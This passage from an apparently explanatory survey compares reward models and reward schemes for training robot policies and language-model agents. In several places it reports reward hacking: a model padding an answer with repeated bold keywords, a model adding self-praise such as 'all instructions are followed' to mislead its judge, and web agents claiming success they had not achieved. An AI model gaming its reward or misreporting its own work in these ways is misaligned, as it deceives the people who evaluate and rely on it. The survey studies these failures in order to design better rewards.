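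Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, used this measure too, but added a harder test with 976 new recordings from three institutions. No reward model in their comparison had trained on these recordings. People had sorted the attempts at each task into failures, mediocre attempts and successes. The test compares pairs of attempts and calculates Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

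A tie counts toward neither number in the numerator. This puts a model with only five possible scores at a disadvantage because it produces more ties.

Robometer scored 0.64, RoboReward 4B 0.50 and RoboReward 8B 0.47. If there were no ties, 0.64 would mean that 82% of pairs were in the right order, and 0.47 would mean 74%. RoboReward 4B did slightly better than RoboReward 8B here, but 8B did better on RoboRewardBench.

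Robometer learns from failures without needing a score for each. Besides predicting progress in successful videos, it learns which of two attempts fulfils an instruction better, so a failure can be useful simply as the worse of a pair. Liang and colleagues tested what each part added:

| Training | Value-order correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
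| Progress and comparisons, with recorded failures | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The value-order correlation barely changed, but the model's ability to rank attempts doubled. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on successful videos and still be poor at telling success from failure, the ability that matters most for training an agent.

When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer only on RoboReward's data, it scored 0.55, still ahead of both RoboReward models. This suggests that Robometer's advantage comes partly from its training method and partly from its larger dataset of more than a million recordings.

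### The ranking in late 2026

Newer models have overtaken RoboReward. In *FLORA*, Leng, Man and colleagues (2026) tested recent general-purpose models and their own reward model, Flora-Rewarder, but took the scores of the older specialised models from earlier papers.

| Model | RoboRewardBench error (lower is better) | Kendall's tau on Robometer's test (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.400 | 0.720 |
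| GPT-6 Astra | 0.554 | 0.823 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.470 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.682 | 0.635 |
| Robometer, best version | 0.750 | 0.655 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.780 | 0.642 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.833 | 0.633 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.882 | 0.631 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.996 | 0.572 |

GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, now beats the older specialised models, RoboReward 8B and Robometer, on both of their benchmarks. Most other recent general-purpose models still have a larger error than RoboReward 8B on RoboRewardBench, but all of those in the table rank attempts better than it does on Robometer's benchmark. RoboReward and Robometer each beat the other on the benchmark that its own developers built. RoboReward's advantage on RoboRewardBench may be partly because the benchmark uses new tasks from the same collections as the model's training data.

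Small differences in error between papers mean little. *Robo2Process* (2026) reports RoboArena errors of 1.089 for RoboReward 4B and 0.996 for 8B, compared with 0.806 and 0.768 in the original paper. These gaps are larger than those between many neighbouring models in the ranking.

Prompting also matters. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, noticed that models tend to treat the robot as if it is doing what the instruction says. When they gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to score progress at "unfolding the shirt", the model wrote a program that rewarded any change in pixels between consecutive frames.

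In their method, a model first describes the video without knowing the instruction, though it gets a list of the objects in the scene. In a separate call, a model reads the description and the instruction, states what success would look like, and scores each moment against that. On Robometer's test, this raised the score of Gemini 3.7 Flash from 0.486 to 0.626. With GPT-6 Astra the method reached 0.714, less than the 0.823 that Leng and colleagues got by asking Astra for scores directly. The protocols differ, so this doesn't show that describing the video first hurts, but strong models may no longer need that step. A description written without the instruction can also be wrong. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 invented a grasp when the researchers had asked only for a description.

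Judging a whole episode is also easier than finding the moment it went wrong. Leng and colleagues had people label 4,861 moments in 40 recordings of two-armed robots as normal, poor or failed. Astra identified none of the 300 failed moments, and no other general model identified more than 11.7%. Flora-Rewarder identified 53.3% of the failed moments, or about 160, but also marked about 11% of the 3,942 normal moments as failed, for more than 400 false alarms. A model good enough to reward finished episodes may therefore still be a poor source of rewards for individual steps.

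### Do better scores lead to better policies?

Other experiments support Lee and Wagenmaker's finding that more accurate reward models train better policies, at least when the difference in accuracy is large. Liang and colleagues trained versions of Robometer on simulated LIBERO data, then used them to train policies on two new tasks, with five runs each. The version that ranked attempts best, with a Kendall's tau of 0.92, also trained policies fastest. Those policies needed a quarter to half as much practice as policies trained with a sparse reward.

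On a real arm, practice with Robometer's reward raised success from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward 4B. In a task with two stages, Robometer reached 70% and RoboReward stayed at 20%. With 20 trials, the 30-point gap is not conclusive, but the 50-point gap on the two-stage task is large. Robometer also scores higher than the 4B model on both benchmarks, so their rankings match the results on the arm. However, Robometer also gave finer-grained rewards, so its accuracy may not fully explain its advantage.

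Memmel and colleagues report an even larger gap. Their robot had to put fruit in a bowl but kept picking up a toy ice cream cone. About 90 minutes of practice with their reward raised success from 10% to 100%. With TOPReward, which uses the probability a model gives to the word "True" when asked whether the robot succeeded, the final success rate was 5%. TOPReward had scored only 0.13 on Robometer's ranking test.

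A reward model's accuracy against human labels is a poor guide to which mistakes a policy will learn from it. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments, Robometer separated successes from failures well overall, yet training with its rewards made the robot open the wrong drawer more often. RoboReward 8B, which has lower error than Robometer on RoboRewardBench, did no better.

Luo and colleagues apply their rule about which outcomes become more common to the policy's own attempts. Researchers record between 120 and 512 attempts by the untrained policy, label those in which the robot acted on the wrong object, and score all the attempts with the reward model. If wrong-object attempts score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. In the drawer task, wrong-object attempts averaged 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts, and the check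 correctly predicted that they would become more common.

The check's predictions were correct in all nine main training experiments, though two of them were made after training. In a set of smaller drawer experiments, the difference between the wrong-drawer score and the average score correlated at 0.80 with the change in wrong-drawer failures. The usual kind of accuracy measure, how well the model separated successes from wrong-drawer failures, correlated at only 0.10 with that change.

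The check takes little work compared with the 5,040 attempts in one of their training runs, and a person can label videos of a real robot by hand. But someone has to decide which failures to look for, and the check can't show how the reward model scores mistakes that the untrained policy never makes.

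## Training robot policies with success rewards and progress rewards

An agent that starts with random weights almost never puts a bowl on a plate, so a sparse binary reward gives it almost nothing to learn from. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a better position because it has already learned by imitation. OpenVLA, for example, learned from 970,000 demonstrations on real robots. *RL-Only Bootstrapping of OpenVLA-OFT for a Novel Cable-Driven Robot Embodiment* (Nurtdinov, Kornaev and Maloletov, 2026) notes that OpenVLA's developers adapted it to new robot set-ups with 10 to 150 demonstrations per task. An improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, reached 97.1% success on LIBERO by imitation alone, up from 76.5% for the original.

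Many of these policies succeed in some attempts before any reinforcement learning, so even a sparse reward gives the algorithm successes and failures to compare. Researchers disagree about whether these policies still need a dense reward.

### The case for a success reward

SimpleVLA-RL and RIPT-VLA, two methods from 2025, train VLAs with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Nurtdinov and colleagues write that SimpleVLA-RL keeps reward design to a minimum and that RIPT-VLA needs at least one demonstration to start.

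Researchers favour success rewards partly because they are easier to trust. They don't require a definition of progress, and they train the policy to raise the same success rate that the final test measures. A success checker can still be wrong, but it produces only one result per attempt, which a person can review. A progress model scores many steps in each attempt, and the policy may learn to exploit an error in any of those scores.

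A trustworthy success reward still leaves the robot free to choose its method. SimpleVLA-RL produced an unplanned shortcut called "pushcut", in which the robot pushed an object to its destination instead of picking it up. Pushing fulfils the instruction "move the cup to the plate", but not "pick up the cup and put it on the plate". A progress reward based on demonstrations might have discouraged the shortcut, which would be useful if the method mattered but a drawback if the robot had found a better one.

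*Where Success Breaks* (Chen, Cao and Shou, 2026) proposes a denser reward, but it also provides some of the best evidence for success rewards. The researchers trained the π0.5 policy to place a block on a coaster, sweep a cube into a dustpan, and insert a plug into a socket with about 3 mm of clearance. For each task, the policy first imitated 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones, then practised in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the real workspace. The researchers then tested it on a real robot 30 times per task.

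The starting policy succeeded in 56.7% of attempts under familiar conditions, and in 41.1% with different lighting, backgrounds and object positions. With only a success reward, GRPO raised these rates to 74.4% and 64.4%, and PPO raised them to 81.1% and 67.8%. DLS, the paper's own method, reached 84.4% and 72.2%. With 90 attempts in each condition, DLS had three more successes than PPO under familiar conditions and four more under unfamiliar ones, differences that could easily be due to chance.

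### Labelling the stage where an attempt fails

DLS uses the true state of the simulator to divide each task into stages. In the block task, reaching the block is worth 0.10, grasping it 0.25, carrying it 0.20 and placing it 0.45. Suppose the robot carries the block to the coaster but gets only halfway through placing it. The attempt then earns a credit of

0.10 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.775

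Actions in the three completed stages receive a reward of 0.775, and actions in the failed stage receive 0. The algorithm converts each reward r into a label, 2r − 1. The completed stages therefore get a label of 0.55, which makes their actions more likely, and the failed stage gets −1, which makes its actions less likely. With a binary reward, every action in the attempt would get −1, including the successful grasp.

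In simulation, the DLS algorithm did not converge reliably with a binary reward. Chen and colleagues report 67.7% success when the reward depended only on the final outcome, compared with 79.4% with stage labels. But GRPO and PPO had improved the policy using the same binary outcome. A likely reason for the difference is that both algorithms compare each attempt with an average or expected result. DLS makes no such comparison, so under a binary reward, a failure pushes the policy away from every action in that attempt.

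The researchers also gave PPO the stage-based reward, leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Success on the real robot rose from 81.1% to 83.3% under familiar conditions and from 67.8% to 70.0% under unfamiliar ones. Each increase is two more successes in 90 attempts. The denser reward therefore made little difference for PPO, and the failure to converge reflects the DLS algorithm more than binary rewards in general.

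The type of dense reward mattered more in DLS itself. Average success under unfamiliar conditions was 72.2% with the stage-based reward and 60.0% with a reward based on distance to the goal. The distance reward was only slightly better than a success reward with a penalty for slow attempts, which averaged 56.7%.

The stage-based reward is also programmed. Adding a task took 35 lines of code and about two hours, so a dense reward may not require a reward model where a digital twin already exists. But the stage-based reward did not replace imitation. On the plug task, the success rate of a policy that skipped the imitation stage stayed close to zero.

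### Predicting success from past attempts

Wu and colleagues learned their dense reward from data, using eVTA₀'s estimates of the probability of success. They compared this reward with three others on LIBERO, using GRPO with groups of eight and 6,400 practice episodes. The policy was a version of π0.5 that had imitated only one demonstration per task. They chose it because it succeeded sometimes at every task but still had room to improve.

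Training with eVTA₀ raised success by 13.8 percentage points on LIBERO-Spatial, 5.6 on LIBERO-Object, 5.4 on LIBERO-Goal and 10.8 on LIBERO-Long, which has the longest tasks. The results on LIBERO-Long differed sharply between rewards:

| Reward | Source | Change in success on LIBERO-Long, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Binary success | Programmed | −1.4 |
| Handcrafted reward from an earlier robot policy | Programmed | +2.2 |
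| Robometer | Learned from demonstrations and comparisons | −13.8 |
| eVTA₀ | Learned from a policy's rollouts | +10.8 |

Each test had 500 attempts, so differences of up to about six points could be due to chance. The binary reward therefore had no detectable effect. The changes with Robometer and eVTA₀ are too large to be explained by chance variation between attempts, but the experiment used one random seed, so another training run could give different results.

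Robometer's result suggests that a dense reward is not always better than a sparse one. Robometer sometimes kept giving high scores after an attempt had gone wrong. On recorded LIBERO rollouts, its Kendall's tau for ranking successes above failures was only 0.03. Fine-tuning on LIBERO data raised this to 0.85, still below eVTA₀'s 0.98.

However, eVTA₀ also had more relevant data than the binary reward. The 1,600 rollouts used to train it did not count toward the practice budget. They came from a different policy, π0, which succeeded in 56% of them. A stricter comparison would let the binary baseline learn from those rollouts too.

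eVTA₀'s extra data also complicates its comparison with PPO's critic, which had the same target when the reward was binary. Over 1,280 episodes on LIBERO-Spatial, PPO with a binary reward struggled to improve and eventually got worse, while PPO with eVTA₀ improved steadily. eVTA₀ was also more accurate than the critic on all four measures, but the critic had started without that data.

### Updating the reward as the policy changes

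Wu and colleagues also used a real robot arm to test whether it helps to update eVTA₀ as the policy changes. In one task, the arm had to take a carrot from a moving conveyor and put it on a plate. In the other, it had to stack one shuttlecock on another.

They recorded 50 attempts by the starting policy, trained eVTA₀ on them, and improved the policy with IQL, an algorithm that learns from recorded attempts. They then recorded 50 attempts by the improved policy, updated eVTA₀ and trained the policy again. For comparison, they trained eVTA₀ once on all 100 attempts and used this fixed version to train another policy.

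| Policy | Carrot: successes in 50 attempts | Shuttlecock: successes in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 32 | 30 |
| Fixed eVTA₀ | 36 | 39 |
| Updated eVTA₀, after one round | 35 | 38 |
| Updated eVTA₀, after two rounds | 42 | 43 |

Over both tasks, two rounds raised success from 62% to 85%, a gain of 23 points with a margin of error of about 12. The 10-point advantage over the fixed model is less certain because its margin of error is about 11. Much of the improvement came from attempts with objects in unfamiliar positions. When the shuttlecock was farther away than in the demonstrations, successes rose from zero to seven out of 10 attempts, compared with four for the fixed model.

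Updating the reward also divided policy training into two rounds, so the schedule may explain part of the difference. The experiment included no policy trained on a binary reward, so the gain of 20 to 26 points per task does not show that the robot needed a dense reward.

### Measuring progress against one demonstration

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, did include a binary reward in their real-robot experiments. Their reward model tracks progress by comparing the robot's movements with a video of one successful attempt:

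1. The researchers divide the video into overlapping clips of five frames and give each clip a progress value between 0 and 1, according to its position in the video.
2. As the robot acts, a network compares its latest movements with every clip and finds the closest match.
3. The match counts only if its score is close to the best score that clip gets when the network compares the video with itself.
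4. The robot receives a reward of 1 if an accepted match is further along than any earlier one, and 0 otherwise.

Each level of progress earns a reward only once, so the robot cannot collect more by repeating a movement. The network learned from ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles, without robot data. However, it uses a video in place of the text instruction, so each new task needs its own video.

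The confidence check in step 3 guards against false positive rewards. Yang and colleagues compared a successful and a failed attempt at folding a shirt. The failed attempt earned half as much reward as the successful one with the check, and almost twice as much without it. When they applied the same rule to Robometer's progress scores, the failed attempt earned 88% as much as the successful one.

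They then trained π0 with DSRL on four real tasks. After 90 practice attempts, they tested each policy 30 times:

| Task | Starting policy | Binary reward | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Take an eraser out of a box | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass a container between two arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

The binary reward improved the policy on every task, and RARM improved it more. The difference was largest in folding, which required the robot to fold the shirt, turn it 45 degrees and fold it again. A robot that completed only the first fold received no reward under the binary reward but received credit for progress under RARM. RARM still needed some experience to become useful, and after 30 practice attempts the policy folded the shirt only four times in 30.

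Robometer did much worse than the binary reward when the robot had to pass the container. RARM's advantage over the binary reward therefore can't come only from being denser, and the accuracy of the reward must matter too.

RARM also did best among the dense rewards on nine simulated tasks, where policies learned from scratch. Those experiments didn't include an agent trained with only a success reward, so they don't show how much any of the dense rewards helped.

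### Adding progress to success

A dense reward can also supplement a success reward, so that errors in the progress score do less harm. In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score progress from 0 to 1. They created failures by making a simulated robot collide with objects, miss its grasp or drop what it was carrying, whereas Lee and Wagenmaker altered successful videos. On Fang and Dong's own test set, the model's average error was 0.081 with failures in its training data and 0.131 without them.

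On LIBERO, they added the score to the simulator's success reward once every five steps:

r = success reward + (5/T) × progress score

Here T is the maximum number of steps in an episode. There are at most T/5 scores and none exceeds 1, so the progress rewards in an episode add up to at most 1. A successful attempt earns at least 1 from the success reward alone, so without discounting, a failed attempt cannot earn more than a successful one, however wrong the progress scores are. Fang and colleagues describe PPO's results with the combined reward as competitive with or better than its results with the success reward alone.

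The real-robot experiments used DSRL but replaced its usual penalty of −1 per step with −1 plus the progress score. Success at stacking cups rose from 60% to 80% with only about 20 practice attempts, and success at putting a ball in a basket rose from 40% to 70% with about 10. These results are promising, but each task had only 10 test attempts. Across both tasks, successes rose from 10 to 15 out of 20, which could be due to chance.

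### Starting without demonstrations

The argument for a dense reward is strongest when a policy has no demonstrations from its robot. Nurtdinov and colleagues tried to control a simulated gripper suspended on cables with OpenVLA-OFT, which had learned mostly from conventional robot arms. Their programmed reward at each step was

r = w₁(previous distance − current distance) + w₂ × success − w₃ × penalty

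The reward uses the distance to the target and penalizes extreme movements, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part counts. Without discounting, the distance terms cancel when the robot moves back and forth, as in potential-based shaping, but a failed attempt still earns more if it ends nearer the target.

After training with PPO, the robot followed the commands "move left", "move right", "move forward" and "move backward" 34.25% of the time. Further training with GRPO raised this to 53.5%. Both stages used the dense reward, and the GRPO stage roughly doubled the training time to 345 hours, so the increase does not measure the benefit of a dense reward.

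The robot also learned to move to a named object, but succeeded in only 39 of 400 attempts. It often approached the right object and then drifted away. The researchers also observed a shortcut similar to pushcut, so dense rewards can lead to shortcuts too.

They argue that a sparse reward would have given too few successes to learn from. This is plausible for a policy that has never controlled the robot, but they did not train one on a sparse reward to check.

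### Does the starting success rate explain the disagreement?

A simple explanation for these results would be that a success reward is enough when a policy often succeeds, but that a dense reward is needed when it rarely does. The table compares the main results. Percentages are success rates after training unless marked as changes.

| Study and task | Starting success | Task length | Sparse reward: source and result | Dense reward: source and result |
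|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, three real tasks | 57% | Up to 40 seconds | Programmed: 81% | Programmed: 83% |
| Yang and colleagues, drawer | 33% | 9 seconds | Human: 77% | Learned: 97% |
| Yang and colleagues, eraser | 17% | 10 seconds | Human: 67% | Learned: 83% |
| Yang and colleagues, passing a container | 7% | 15 seconds | Human: 47% | Learned: 77% |
| Yang and colleagues, folding | 7% | 50 seconds | Human: 23% | Learned: 83% |
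| Wu and colleagues, LIBERO-Long | Above zero on every task | Up to 480 steps | Programmed: −1.4 points | Learned: +10.8 points |
| Fang and colleagues, cups and ball | Low | One object to move | Success signal: 60% and 40% | Learned, with success signal: 80% and 70% |
| Jiang and colleagues, LIBERO-Long | 14% | Mostly two-part tasks | Programmed: 15%; learned, in a video model: 36% | Learned: comparable to the learned sparse reward |
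| Nurtdinov and colleagues, directions | No demonstrations | One movement | Not tested | Programmed: 54% |

Two results fit the explanation well. The dense reward added only two points when the starting rate was 57%, but it added 60 points in the folding task, which started at 7%.

However, a low starting success rate does not by itself prevent a policy from learning from a sparse reward. Success at passing the container also started at 7%, and the binary reward alone raised it to 47%. In Lee and Wagenmaker's robot trials, a binary reward given by a person raised success on one task from 5% to 75%.

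Task length may explain the difference between passing the container and folding the shirt. At a success rate of 7%, 90 practice attempts contain about six successes in either task. The policy makes up to 12 decisions when passing the container and up to 40 when folding, so the algorithm has more decisions to evaluate after a success in folding. The tasks also differ in other ways, and their true starting rates may not have been equal. Each rate was estimated from two successes in 30 attempts, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 2% and 21%.

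A high starting success rate does not guarantee fast learning either. In the LIBERO experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the baseline was OpenVLA-OFT trained with GRPO and a programmed success reward. A version that had first imitated one demonstration per task improved only from an average of 40.5% to 44.6%, even though most GRPO groups should contain a useful signal at that starting rate.

When the policy practised inside a video model instead, average success rose to 69.5%, and a learned success classifier worked about as well there as a dense reward. The policy with the programmed reward may therefore have needed more practice rather than a denser reward. In the video model, some attempts could also start near the point where the policy tended to fail, which shortened the task.

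The number of training attempts could also explain why a binary reward worked for Chen and colleagues but not for Wu and colleagues. The settings for DLS imply roughly 60,000 to 80,000 simulated attempts per task, and its PPO and GRPO baselines had the same computing budget. Wu and colleagues allowed 6,400 attempts for ten tasks. But attempt counts can be compared fairly only within one algorithm. DSRL improved policies with 90 attempts or fewer because it reuses earlier attempts and adjusts only the starting noise of an existing policy.

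The starting success rate is therefore only part of the explanation. Task length, the amount of practice, the algorithm and the accuracy of the dense reward also differ between these studies, and none of them varied only the starting rate. Researchers could isolate its effect by saving one policy at several points during imitation, then training each version separately with each reward, on the same task and for the same number of attempts.

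## Language-model agents: programmed checks and learned judges

Like a pretrained robot policy, a language model usually gets some attempts right before reinforcement learning begins, so it can learn from a sparse reward. Its rollouts are written responses or sequences of clicks and keystrokes on a website. A program can check some of these attempts, for example by counting the words in a response or looking up an order in an online shop's database. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For requirements such as "be tactful", developers use a learned judge, usually another language model that reads the attempt and grades it.

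Many requests involve both kinds of requirement. Suppose a user tells a web agent, "On the listing for the blue bicycle, post a comment that offers $180 in under 100 words, and be tactful." A program can check that the comment is under the right listing, contains "$180", and has fewer than 100 words, but a judge has to decide whether it is tactful. The table shows two ways to turn these four results into a reward, using invented comments posted under the right listing.

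| Comment | Programmed checks passed | Judged tactful? | All-or-nothing reward | Share of requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, 60 words, "$180" | 3 of 3 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| "It's scratched. $180, take it or leave it." | 3 of 3 | No | 0 | 0.75 |
| Polite, 130 words, "$180" | 2 of 3 | Yes | 0 | 0.75 |
| Polite, 60 words, "180 dollars" | 2 of 3 | Yes | 0 (false negative) | 0.75 |
| Rude, "$180", ends with "This is a very tactful comment" | 3 of 3 | Yes | 1 (false positive) | 1 |

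The program wrongly rejects the fourth comment because of how the price is written, and the judge wrongly accepts the fifth because of its self-praise. Both rewards arrive once, when the agent has finished, so neither is dense, though the judge's is more finely graded.

### Constraints that a program can check

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on programmed checks teaches a model to follow constraints it has not practised. IFEval, the most popular benchmark for following such constraints, has only 25 types, and the researchers found that most models overfit to them. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions.

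They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, with GRPO on the IFEval constraint types and 29 others, none of which appear in IFBench. Each prompt had one or more constraints, and the reward added up the results for each constraint, so a response could earn partial credit. AlpacaEval 2, in the last column, uses a language model to judge the general quality of responses.

| Training | IFEval, familiar constraints | IFBench, unseen constraints | AlpacaEval 2 |
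|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Programmed checks | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Programmed checks and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training with programmed checks alone raised the model's score on unseen constraints by 19 points, but it still failed more than half the time, and its general answers got worse. One prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required at least 972 words and certain keywords. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold over and over, and a response like this can pass every check without answering the question.

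To discourage such responses, the researchers added a general reward model. A response that had earned any reward from the checks gained 1 more if the reward model scored it above 7, which was about average, and lost 0.5 otherwise. This restored most of the lost quality but erased about three quarters of the gain on unseen constraints. Shorter training may explain part of that drop, since this run lasted 1,100 steps instead of the typical 2,000.

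Models also did consistently worse on familiar constraints when training used a different range of numbers from the test, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences instead of 1 to 20. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers avoided this.

Pyatkin and colleagues used the same checks to pair better responses with worse ones, then trained on the pairs with DPO, which does not have the model generate new responses during training. From the same starting model, DPO reached 79.7 on IFEval and GRPO reached 89.7. Their IFBench scores were much closer, at 29.3 for DPO and 30.6 for GRPO.

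### Rubrics and partial credit

As in the bicycle example, *VerIF* (2025) uses code to check constraints such as length and a language model to judge softer ones such as style. The full method scored 84.5% on IFEval, compared with 76.2% without the code and 74.7% without the judge, so the judge helped even on a test where a program can check every constraint. On another benchmark, CFBench, removing the code made almost no difference, but removing the judge cut the score from 72% to 59%.

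Another approach is to have a model judge everything, guided by a rubric that breaks the request into yes-or-no questions. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for hikes in the Ozarks. Its seven questions include whether the response recommends five to eight hikes, orders them by duration, and puts each trail name in a bold, italic and underlined header. One response met every requirement except the header format, so it would earn 0 under an all-or-nothing reward and 6/7, or 0.86, under partial credit.

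Their training method, RIFL, uses one fine-tuned model to write the rubrics and another to apply them. Fine-tuning on experts' verdicts raised the second model's agreement with people from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728. The researchers then trained Llama 4 Maverick with three versions of the reward. The table gives the percentage of test responses that met every requirement.

| Reward | Complex single requests | Instructions from earlier turns | Developer's standing instructions | Reported average |
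|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Partial credit | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Half of each | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

The all-or-nothing reward had the best average score, but it had an advantage because the test gives no partial credit. The partial-credit reward scored eight points higher on instructions from earlier turns. The mixed reward's rank is uncertain because its three scores average 52.8, not the reported 55.7. He et al. call the comparison preliminary.

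The starting model probably mattered too. Llama 4 Maverick already met every requirement in about half of its test responses, so an all-or-nothing reward had plenty of successes to reinforce. A weaker model that met each of seven requirements half the time, independently, would meet all seven in only 0.8% of responses. Only about 6% of groups of eight responses would contain a success, and the case for partial credit would be much stronger.

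Early in RIFL's development, the model learned to add sentences such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into giving a high reward. The researchers added two questions to every rubric, one about odd additions such as self-praise and one about whether the response is cut off. They report that this solved the problem.

### Grading answers within a programmed verdict

A learned score can also supplement a programmed verdict without being able to overrule it. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues developed such a method, HERO, for mathematics in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025). They first compared the errors of programs and a reward model on 750 answers to problems that are hard to grade, for example because the same answer can take several forms. The best program accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. With a low threshold, the reward model accepted 91.7%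 of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. With a high threshold, it still accepted 18.1% of the wrong answers and missed more correct ones than the best program did.

HERO uses the program to divide a group of answers into correct and incorrect, then uses the reward model to rank the answers within each part. Let u be an answer's reward-model score, rescaled so that the lowest score in its part is 0 and the highest is 1. The reward is

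- −α + 2αu if the program rejects the answer
- (1 − β) + 2βu if the program accepts it

Suppose the program accepts two answers, which the reward model scores at 2 and 6, and rejects two others, scored at 1 and 7. With α and β both at 0.05, the accepted answers earn 0.95 and 1.05, and the rejected ones earn −0.05 and 0.05. The reward model scores a rejected answer highest, but that answer still earns far less than either accepted one. Accepted answers always earn more than rejected ones when α + β is less than 1. HERO also gives up to four times as much weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary most.

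The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 2,000 problems at a time. Before reinforcement learning, it averaged 48.2 on easy-to-check tests and 47.1 on hard-to-check tests.

| Training problems | Reward model only | Program only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Half of each | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

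HERO beat the better of the other two by 1.7 to 9.2 points in all six comparisons. With a weaker starting model, its lead was between 2 and 6 points. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with one ten times larger made little difference. In a separate test, ranking the wrong answers helped more than ranking the correct ones.

That ranking lets GRPO learn from groups with no correct answer, but in those groups no programmed verdict limits the reward model's influence. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 change the policy as much as rewards between −0.5 and 0.5. If the reward model gives higher scores to a particular kind of mistake, training on these groups will reinforce that mistake, as happened with the robot that opened the wrong drawer.

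All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where the program compares the final answer with a known one. Programmed checks on an instruction, however, often cover only part of it. In the bicycle example, HERO would give the rude comment that passes all three checks at least 0.95 and the polite 130-word comment at most 0.05. Ranking within each group could favour the politest of the comments that passed, but could not lower a rude one into the range for comments that failed.

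In *RLSR*, Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) tested a graded reward on general instruction following. The reward is the similarity in meaning between the model's response and a human-written one, as measured by a pretrained network. One 7-billion-parameter model won 26.3% of its AlpacaEval comparisons after this training, against 21.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same human responses. The comparison did not include a programmed reward, so it cannot show whether learned or programmed rewards work better.

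### Sparse reward for discovery, dense teaching for smaller models

HERO's title calls its reward "dense", but the reward model gives one score per answer. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) studied a signal that is dense in the fuller sense, because it covers every token (a word or part of a word). They asked how to use a limited supply of problems with checkable answers when the aim is a good small model. One option is to train the small model on them directly with a sparse reward. The researchers instead used them to train a larger model, which then taught the small one:

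1. The larger model practises with a sparse reward for correct answers.
2. The small model learns to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token.
3. The small model writes its own answers, and the larger model supplies its probabilities at every token as a guide.
4. If useful, the small model then practises with the sparse reward itself.

A 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 79.3% on the MATH benchmark when trained with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and 75.9% when trained directly on the sparse reward. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the scores were 25.2% and 19.8%, a difference of less than two problems.

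A small model taught with the dense signal did worse than one trained directly on the sparse reward if its teacher had not first practised with that reward. Xu and colleagues found the same ranking in a second family of models and, on coding tasks, in a third. They conclude that sparse reward is most useful for models that can explore and discover better behaviour, and that dense teaching is better for passing this behaviour on to a smaller model.

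That agrees with the robot experiments in which a sparse reward worked for policies that already succeeded sometimes. But the teacher's signal differs from a robot's progress reward because it transfers a solution the larger model has already found. The evidence is also limited to mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. For an instruction such as "be tactful", the teacher's first stage would need a learned judge, and the small model could learn from the teacher whatever habits that judge had rewarded.

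### How rules and judges err on the web

Even a programmed check can be quite unreliable on a website. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared six experts' labels for 1,302 attempts by four web agents with the verdicts of the benchmarks' programmed checks and of 12 model judges. For every 100 real successes, the programmed checks accepted about 56, along with 11 failures. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, accepted about 83 successes and 36 failures. Of the attempts the programmed checks accepted, 83.8% were real successes, and no judge had a precision above 70% on the same measure.

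The rules often rejected correct answers because of their wording. In one task, an agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. It answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, but the rule accepted only the park's name by itself. The judges more often passed agents that had missed a step. An agent that had to buy a box of cereal put the box in the basket and stopped, but the judge recorded a purchase. Judges also tended to accept the agent's own account. An agent that opened the wrong product page wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge accepted the claim.

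These errors can change which agent looks better. The table gives success rates (%) on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of common kinds of website.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 64.1 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 50.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 18.4 |

Both the judge and the rules put Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o, although the experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead.

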